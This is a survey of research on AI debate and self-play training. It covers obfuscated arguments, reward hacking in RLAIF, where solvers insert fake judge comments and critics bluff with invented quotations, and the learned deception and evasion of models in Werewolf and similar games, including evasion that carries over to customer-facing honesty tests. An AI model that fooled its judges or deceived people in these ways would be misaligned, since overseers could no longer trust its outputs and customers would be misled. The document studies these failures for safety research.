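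"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first player objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point, without seeing a full list of the arguments for each place. If the first player switches from Alaska to Hawaii, that player loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line of argument out of many possible ones, and the hope is that two strong players will choose the one that matters.

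Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both players and that self-play can find it.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose a player claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but the player also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong count, the player splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and test whether that last number is prime.

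The general version uses a judge $H$ that can do only fairly quick calculations. The first player can win a debate about question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, there is an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first player has a further statement that keeps it on course to win. A debate with only one statement covers NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect players, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

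"AI safety via debate" tested the method with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When it saw six, debate over which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The players could choose the pixels but couldn't fake them, so the judge had some real evidence, which a judge who reads only the players' words may lack.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

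In the debate about primes, the opponent always knows which half is false, but opponents in other debates may not know where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human players and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous wording, and changes to the rules fixed much of this. One rule lets an opponent question a saved copy of a debater, which doesn't know what has been said since it was saved. But the researchers found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

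One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is composite, but finding its factors is extraordinarily hard. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't reliably say which, because anyone who could do that could also factor RSA-2048.

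Barnes and Christiano think a judge would probably see through this example, but they built more natural ones for all the physics questions they were studying. The method is to keep adding subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough of these, an argument for a wrong answer almost certainly includes a false subclaim, but the debater may not know which one it is.

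An honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain a mistake. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find nothing wrong. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, ten random checks will find it only 1 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be used to verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

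*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing who has to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. For the two claims about RSA-2048, the estimator could give each a probability of one half. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't tell which way the estimator is wrong, and on average it gains nothing by guessing.

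This makes the task harder for honest provers. Suppose an honest argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right. Multiplying these estimates gives the whole argument only a 37 per cent chance, although no estimate is off by more than a point. The protocol therefore requires *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. The case for a program with many overlapping tests might qualify, because it doesn't depend on any one test.

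Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument beats any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator, using computing power comparable to the prover's, beats a dishonest prover on average, with or without stability. (The main theorem in their first version had an error because of how it defined stability. A July 2026 version corrects it.) An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose. The researchers accept this as the safer kind of mistake, since the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The original problem therefore remains for true claims that nobody can support with a stable argument.

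The proofs assume that both players play well, and training may not produce such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both players started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a much stronger model checked the last subclaim in each debate. The estimator trained on the Brier score, $-(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is its estimated probability that a subclaim is true, and $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover learned by policy gradient, with rewards for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

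Guan and Hou found problems with every assumption they examined. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and in a sample debate they stayed near one half at every level. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support. The stronger model's verdicts were noisy, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar problems.

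Guan and Hou argue that the theory's incentives don't translate into something gradient training can learn, and that this isn't just a matter of scale. Their data aren't enough to establish this. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed it, and the results don't show what would happen with a prover that had learned to play well. The debates were also shallow, and none included deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say they haven't refuted the theory.

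### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Simpler forms of debate have worked better in training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions with two possible answers and found that judges became more accurate at choosing between the two. But they assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and the experiment couldn't show that debate teaches a model to give better answers.

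Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the score. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution to a competition maths problem. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and critique and decides whether the solver's final answer is right.

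This judge stays frozen during training. It votes eight times on each solution. The solver's score is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's score is the remaining share, so the game is constant-sum. If six votes go to the solver, for example, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. For some problems in a batch, the algorithm trains the solver by sampling several solutions and a critique of each. For the others, it trains the critic by sampling several critiques of a single solution.

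Kenton and colleagues kept each problem's reference answer out of debate training and used it only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Debate was compared with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge gave a score based only on the solution. In the other, the solver got 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

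| Source of the solver's score | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The reference answers gave 4.7 points more than the judge alone, and debate gained 2.1 of those points:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The figure is rough, because the reference-answer result comes from a single run. If its true peak were 75.9 per cent, the lower end of the uncertainty range, the same 2.1 points would be about 65 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues give a probability of 99.87 per cent that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

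### What happened after the peak

The results from later in training matter more than the 2-point gain. With the judge alone, the solver's score kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Accuracy levelled off near its peak when there was also a critic.

Kenton and colleagues could find each peak because they had the reference answers. On a task without them, nobody would know when to stop training, and the rising score would make the run look better as the model got worse. On such a task, a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that briefly reaches a slightly higher peak and then falls.

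They measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (h-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Among all solutions, $a$ is the share that are right, and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. In the invented example below, a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

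| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average score | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The score rises by 0.26 although the solver hasn't improved. In the real runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn to do this, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

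Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on reference answers did much worse on unseen problems, while the model scored by the judge alone lost less of its reward on them. This suggests that a model could learn a trick from even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

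Other changes to the task didn't help. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the solver learned to fool it faster. Making the solver write numbered steps of limited length led to a lower peak and a steeper fall.

### What the critic learned

The critic learned to fool the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every game, because the judge tends to favour length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

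One version of the critic's instructions required it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but this made no lasting difference. Early in training the critic often confirmed them, but it earns points only when the judge rejects a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its objections pointed to steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

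Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very concerned about a one-sided critic, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue the case whatever the truth. A one-sided critic is reasonable as long as critiques of wrong solutions work better than critiques of right ones. But a word limit may weaken the good critiques too, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. The method also needs both players to try to win. Two copies of a model that already shared a hidden aim could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

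In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and let the critic learn from the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. This suggests that the difficulty lay mainly in convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

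The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, including invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy held up best when the solver could rebut the critique, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge nearly matched one trained under the normal judge with only a critique. The rebuttals were often shouting matches in capital letters, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

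A steady win rate can hide strategy cycles, so Kenton and colleagues played solvers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Later solvers did better against a given critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given solver until about 25 per cent. After that, neither clearly improved, and there was no obvious cycling. The versions compared were 5 per cent of the training run apart, so the test could easily miss a slower cycle.

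They also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training on the judge's verdicts taught it to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, and it reached about the same peak as usual. They admit this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Debate can improve a solver while making the judge's verdicts worse. In concurrent work discussed by Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to train debaters on an easier set of maths problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge's verdicts deteriorated. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The starting model could already solve most of them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped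 it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

The two results are compatible because a policy gradient depends on differences between scores. Suppose an aggressive critic gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of incorrect ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but they earn 0.20 on average while incorrect ones earn 0.05, so training still favours correctness. If the critic gets the judge to reject every solution, the scores no longer differ and the solver can't learn from them.

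Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at whether the critic needs training at all. The group used *best-of-n* selection, a cheap stand-in for training in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one the judge likes most. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solver was right after each exchange. If $N$ solutions are ranked from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the chance that best-of-$n$ picks the one with rank $r$ is

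$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the judge's favourite comes up 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random pick. The critic's choices follow the same formula with the ranking reversed. Changing $n$ for one player at a time shows how much each player's effort contributes.

On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Using the critic's best critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on coding problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs in Lean. A rebuttal improved accuracy on the coding problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better.

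Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train both players together. The difference may come from how strongly the solver is optimized to fool the judge. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already produces, whereas a long training run can find a trick the original model almost never uses and make the model repeat it on every problem. An ordinary critic might be enough for best-of-n but not for long training. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its selection may have been too weak for a better critic to matter, and its main results come from only 28 questions.

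### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models without training them. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and the weaker one judged it. The paper compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its answer and there is no critic. It scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of summarising what it had read.

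| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

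Debate helped the first three pairs, though the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains for the other two pairs were indistinguishable from zero. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to rely on.

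In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while its treatment of right answers hardly changed. This is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for a mistake. Rebuttals made no measurable difference to these verdicts, but the experiment can't show whether they would help during training.

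Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. In both failures, the critic had nothing to add and the judge didn't check, so it is hard to tell which half of the condition matters more. A developer with some labelled examples can still test for both problems before training.

People may make better use of a debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief. In some tests with model judges, the researchers used the prompt to give half of them a false belief.

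| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with beliefs from the prompt | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with beliefs from the prompt | 52.3% | 50.8% |

People who heard both sides improved by 16 points, while those who heard only one side didn't. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate didn't raise accuracy further. Panels of models didn't gain significantly from the debate under any voting rule.

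The title overstates the contrast a little. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, and so did GPT-4o when the prompt gave it beliefs. The people also had far more room to improve than most of the models without added beliefs, because they started below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even after the debate, they were right less often than Claude Sonnet 4 was after the debate had misled it. The results for the weakest models are more worrying. Gemma was fairly accurate before the debate but no better than chance afterwards, and a policy trained on such verdicts would learn very little about the truth.

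### Judges that answer first

A judge can also become harder to fool without a critic if it works out its own answer before considering someone else's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

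If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, the judge's pass rate is too high by

$$(1-a)\cdot \text{FPR} - a \cdot \text{FNR}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. The excess can't be larger than $1-a$, so a model that is usually right has little to gain by fooling the judge. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with almost no reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84 per cent of the time before training, and the excess after training was only 0.09.

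Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Larger Qwen models and models from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted wrong answers from the trained model. Even when judges from all three families had to accept an answer, 55 per cent of the wrong ones passed, up from 44 per cent before training. Training against the whole panel didn't help either. Judges that look for plausibility seem to share many weaknesses, so a majority or even unanimous vote offers less protection than it appears to.

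The order of the judge's steps made a much larger difference. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. When Zhou used this kind of judge in training, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at zero. A judge that answers independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only on problems it gets wrong itself.

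This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve about 93 per cent of the problems it marked when it was free to reason, so it was far stronger than the weakened solver. Debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the models they judge. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues couldn't solve a third of its problems. If it accepted only solutions that matched its own answer, it would usually reject correct solutions to those problems, and the policy would earn almost no reward for getting better than its judge. The remedy also doesn't suit research plans, which have no single answer to match.

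## Conversation and hidden-role games: social skill, deception and credit for bad turns

Haggling over apples has no single right answer, but people can do it well or badly. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, a self-play method intended to teach this kind of skill by having one model play every participant in a conversation.

At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and one participant's role, then writes that participant's next message. It does this for everyone at once, so nobody sees the others' new messages until the following turn. The conversation can end when someone reaches their goal, leaves or runs out of turns. Each participant then gets one score.

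### Haggling in front of GPT-5

SOTOPIA, the first of OMAR's two settings, is a collection of role-play scenarios for two characters, each with a background, a goal and a secret. In one, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a shop owner wants to pay $1.50. Jiang and colleagues used about 3,200 scenarios for training and 500 for testing. They first trained Qwen-2.5-7B on example conversations, then had it play both characters for up to five turns each. GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, and the combined score was the reward.

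| Criteria | Range |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal, believability, gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 each |
| Keeping the secret, obeying social rules | −10 to 0 each |
| Relationship, financial benefit | −5 to 5 each |

In the test, the trained model held 100 conversations with the original Qwen model. It did moderately better on the criteria it had trained on. The gains were larger on five new criteria, including persuasion and empathy, and largest on willingness to compromise. In the apple scenario, for instance, the trained model offered $1.80 a pound for a bulk order.

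The scoring gives characters with competing goals good reason to cooperate, though Jiang and colleagues find it notable that the characters learned to. In an invented example, if the buyer gives in completely, the judge might give the seller 10 for the goal and −3 for the relationship, and the buyer 0 and −3. If they settle on $1.80, the seller might get 7 and 3, and the buyer 5 and 3. A compromise can therefore raise both totals, here the seller's from 7 to 10 and the buyer's from −3 to 8.

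A sincere promise and an empty one also get the same score. In another scenario, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a friend a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the promise earns its full reward whether or not the character would keep it.

A larger problem is that GPT-5 both supplied the reward and graded the test. The model's social skills may have improved, or it may have learned to produce the kind of text GPT-5 scores highly. The five new criteria can't distinguish between these explanations, because GPT-5 applied them too. OMAR also beat an earlier method, SOTOPIA-RL, on every criterion, but SOTOPIA-RL was trained with a different reward model, so OMAR had an advantage when GPT-5 did the grading. Comparing OMAR with the original Qwen model also doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of the example conversations.

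### Werewolf

The other setting, the game Werewolf, needs no judge to decide the result. Six or nine players each get a secret role. The werewolves know each other and kill a villager each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to eliminate one player. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can check a player's role at night. The villagers win by eliminating all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

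Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 3,200 Werewolf samples, scoring each player 1 if their team won and 0 if it lost. Players eliminated early got 75 per cent of that score. The discount affects only winners, because losers already score 0, and it slightly discourages useful sacrifices. A villager who dies early by drawing the werewolves' attack away from the Seer gets 0.75 for a win instead of 1.

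The werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent with the trained model. Jiang and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for the villagers, so the gain could come entirely from better deception. They also counted certain behaviours in players who did and didn't survive.

| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
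| Werewolf helps another werewolf | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a special role | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

They take this as evidence that social skill helps players survive. That may be true, but players who live longer also speak more often, so they have more chances to show each behaviour. The comparison also doesn't show that training taught any of these skills, because it isn't between the model before and after training.

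### Credit for turns, then for tokens

The only training signal for every message in the conversation is a single score at the end. Jiang and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO, because GRPO would compare the participants' scores with each other, and the participants have different roles and affect one another's results. In PPO, a policy-gradient method, a second network predicts the final score as the conversation goes on, and this prediction serves as the baseline.

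Running this calculation over every token of a long conversation gives very noisy results, so OMAR splits it into two levels. It first treats each turn as one step. If a player has $K$ turns, the credit for turn $k$ is

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-k}\,\delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = r_j + \gamma V_{j+1} - V_j$$

Here $V_j$ is the predicted score at the last token of turn $j$, with $V_{K+1}=0$. The reward $r_j$ is 0 until the last turn, when it equals the player's final score $R$. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the credit for earlier turns, and $\lambda$ sets how much the calculation relies on the actual result instead of the predictions. With $\lambda=1$, most terms cancel and leave

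$$A_k = \gamma^{K-k}R - V_k$$

OMAR then treats $A_k$ as a reward at the end of turn $k$ and repeats the calculation over the tokens inside that turn. For five turns of 200 tokens each, the calculation runs over one chain of five turns and five chains of 200 tokens, whereas ordinary PPO would use a single chain of 1,000 tokens. This reduces the noise but adds no information about which turns were good.

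### How nonsense wins at Werewolf

In an invented game without night killings, Anna and Ben are werewolves and the other five players are villagers. On the first day, Anna points out that Clara has changed her story, and the village votes Clara out. On the second day, Anna copies a line of the game's instructions and adds a few words in another language. Ben covers for her and talks the village into eliminating Dev. On the third day, Anna vouches for Ben, and the village votes Eve out. That leaves two werewolves and two villagers, so the werewolves win.

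The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and a predicted score of 0.5 throughout.

| Anna's turn | Credit after this win | Credit if her team had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses Clara and gives a reason | +0.31 | −0.50 |
| Writes nonsense | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| Vouches for Ben | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The nonsense gets more credit than the sensible accusation only because it came later. If Clara had correctly named Anna as a werewolf on the first day, that message would get −0.50 because Clara's team lost.

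A better prediction doesn't necessarily help. OMAR takes $V_k$ from the last token of the turn, when the model has already written nearly all of the message. If the nonsense in the message causes the second network to lower its prediction to 0.3, the formula raises the credit for that turn to 0.60.

Averaging over many games should eventually correct such mistakes, provided that nonsense makes a team lose more often. This may not be true in self-play. If both teams are copies of a model that has started to produce nonsense, one of them still wins every game, so the nonsense does not lower the model's average reward.

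### Human examples, filters and early stopping

Jiang and colleagues used three remedies. They first trained the model on good conversations, which for Werewolf came from games between human experts. During self-play, GPT-5 checked that each message sounded natural, showed some reasoning, had the right format and avoided faults such as repeated instructions or mixed languages. A turn that failed got a turn-level reward of zero. They also stopped training when too many turns failed the check or when the model's choice of words kept growing more random. They write that without these measures, training "fails easily" and produces little of value.

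The paper doesn't report removing the remedies one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The filter would cut the credit for Anna's nonsense from +0.40 to 0. If it works the same way on the losing team, nonsense there would also get 0, while a sensible message would get −0.50. The filter would then remove the reward for nonsense without penalizing it. It also reintroduces a judge, which the game's rules had made unnecessary. Together, the filter and the expert games weaken the paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision".

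Another way to discourage babbling is to have the model play against an opponent. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, using only wins and losses and a penalty for unusable replies. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then played one seat, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. In tests where the model played a whole team, its win rate was 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after the further training. On three unfamiliar hidden-role games it rose from 40 to 54 per cent. Self-play from the same starting point improved results at first, but after about 90 updates the model collapsed into writing messages that ran on to the length limit. Imitation alone evidently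 wasn't enough to prevent this. In SPIRAL's poker experiments, self-play had worked better than training against fixed opponents, so the better choice seems to depend on the game.

The surviving run also produced bad turns. In one Werewolf game, the Seer remarked that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers, including Shirley herself, repeated this word for word, and the village eliminated a werewolf and won. Copying helped the villagers coordinate their votes, so rewarding it made some sense. Near-copies rose from 19 per cent of speeches to 52 per cent, then fell to 24 per cent with more training. By then the model's win rate on the unfamiliar games had dropped from 54 to 45 per cent. In a rerun, the gain on these games disappeared even earlier.

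Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had less success using only wins and losses as the reward. In their Werewolf run, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. The clearest improvement came from the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent. The Assassin learned to say very little during the game and focus on that guess, a good strategy that gives the model little practice at conversation.

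They got steadier results by rewarding specific skills. To test a message about a proposed team in Avalon, they had the other players vote before and after reading it. The reward depended on the final vote and on how many votes had changed in the intended direction. A nonsensical message that changes no votes gets nothing for the second part, even if the sender's team later wins. Over training, the share of votes with the intended result rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models. Zhang and colleagues combined rewards for reading hidden roles and influencing votes in six-player Werewolf, and the trained team's win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100. Rewarding specific skills solves much of the credit problem, but it also directly rewards a model for changing other players' minds, sometimes in favour of a lie.

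### Success at deceiving

A werewolf that tells the truth about its role will usually lose, so the score is meant to reward concealment and manipulation. A model that learns them isn't reward hacking. But a developer may want the model to learn persuasion and insight into other people without learning to lie, and the score can't separate those skills from lying.

He and colleagues found that models learned rather different things from playing each side of these games. The table gives win rates over all six games before and after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen3.8-27B was not used in training.

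| Side and opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden players, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model's skill at finding liars carried over to a new opponent, but its skill at lying didn't carry over at all, apparently because it had learned which lies worked on Gemma.

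Its lies also changed. Hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent in 34 per cent of speeches, up from 22, but said things they knew to be false in 8 per cent, down from 13. An accusation is safer than a false claim about the game because the other players can't check an accusation against the record.

### Whether the lying leaves the game

The most direct evidence comes from He et al., who tested the same models on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. A response counts as a partial lie if it conceals the problem or dodges the question.

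| Training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Plus 180 updates on games | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Plus 240 updates on games | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outside the games, training made no significant difference to how often the model told the truth, but the model replaced outright lies with evasions, much as it had in the games. Its style of deception therefore seems to have carried over, and a customer may find an evasion harder to catch than a plain lie. The model had practised both sides of each game, so opposite effects of the two roles could have cancelled out. A cleaner test would train one copy only as a werewolf and another only as a villager, then compare their honesty outside the games.

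Other studies approach the question less directly:

- El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. This shows that competition can reward lying, but the tests used the same kinds of task as the training.
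- Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents rewrite their own strategies for winning contracts. Strategies written to mislead worked better in nine new bidding scenarios than strategies written to be honest. The agents changed only their instructions, not their parameters, and never left the bidding game.
- *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on an honesty test with how often they won as impostors in a hidden-role game. It makes no claim that either predicts the other.

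Some evidence suggests that lying in a game and lying elsewhere may share some machinery inside the models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted a Llama model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it played the impostors in Among Us. Their win rate fell from 51 per cent to 5 or 20 per cent, depending on the method. If the machinery is shared, training one kind of lying could affect the other, but the experiment did not test whether training on a game changes a model's honesty elsewhere.

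Models also deceive in games that assign nobody a deceptive role. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room carries a penalty. That agent can warn the others and still get the top score. Yet eight leading models deceived the other agents in 73 per cent of runs, under a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. Rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for three models. Even so, a study that finds deception after game training has to measure how much the model deceived before training.

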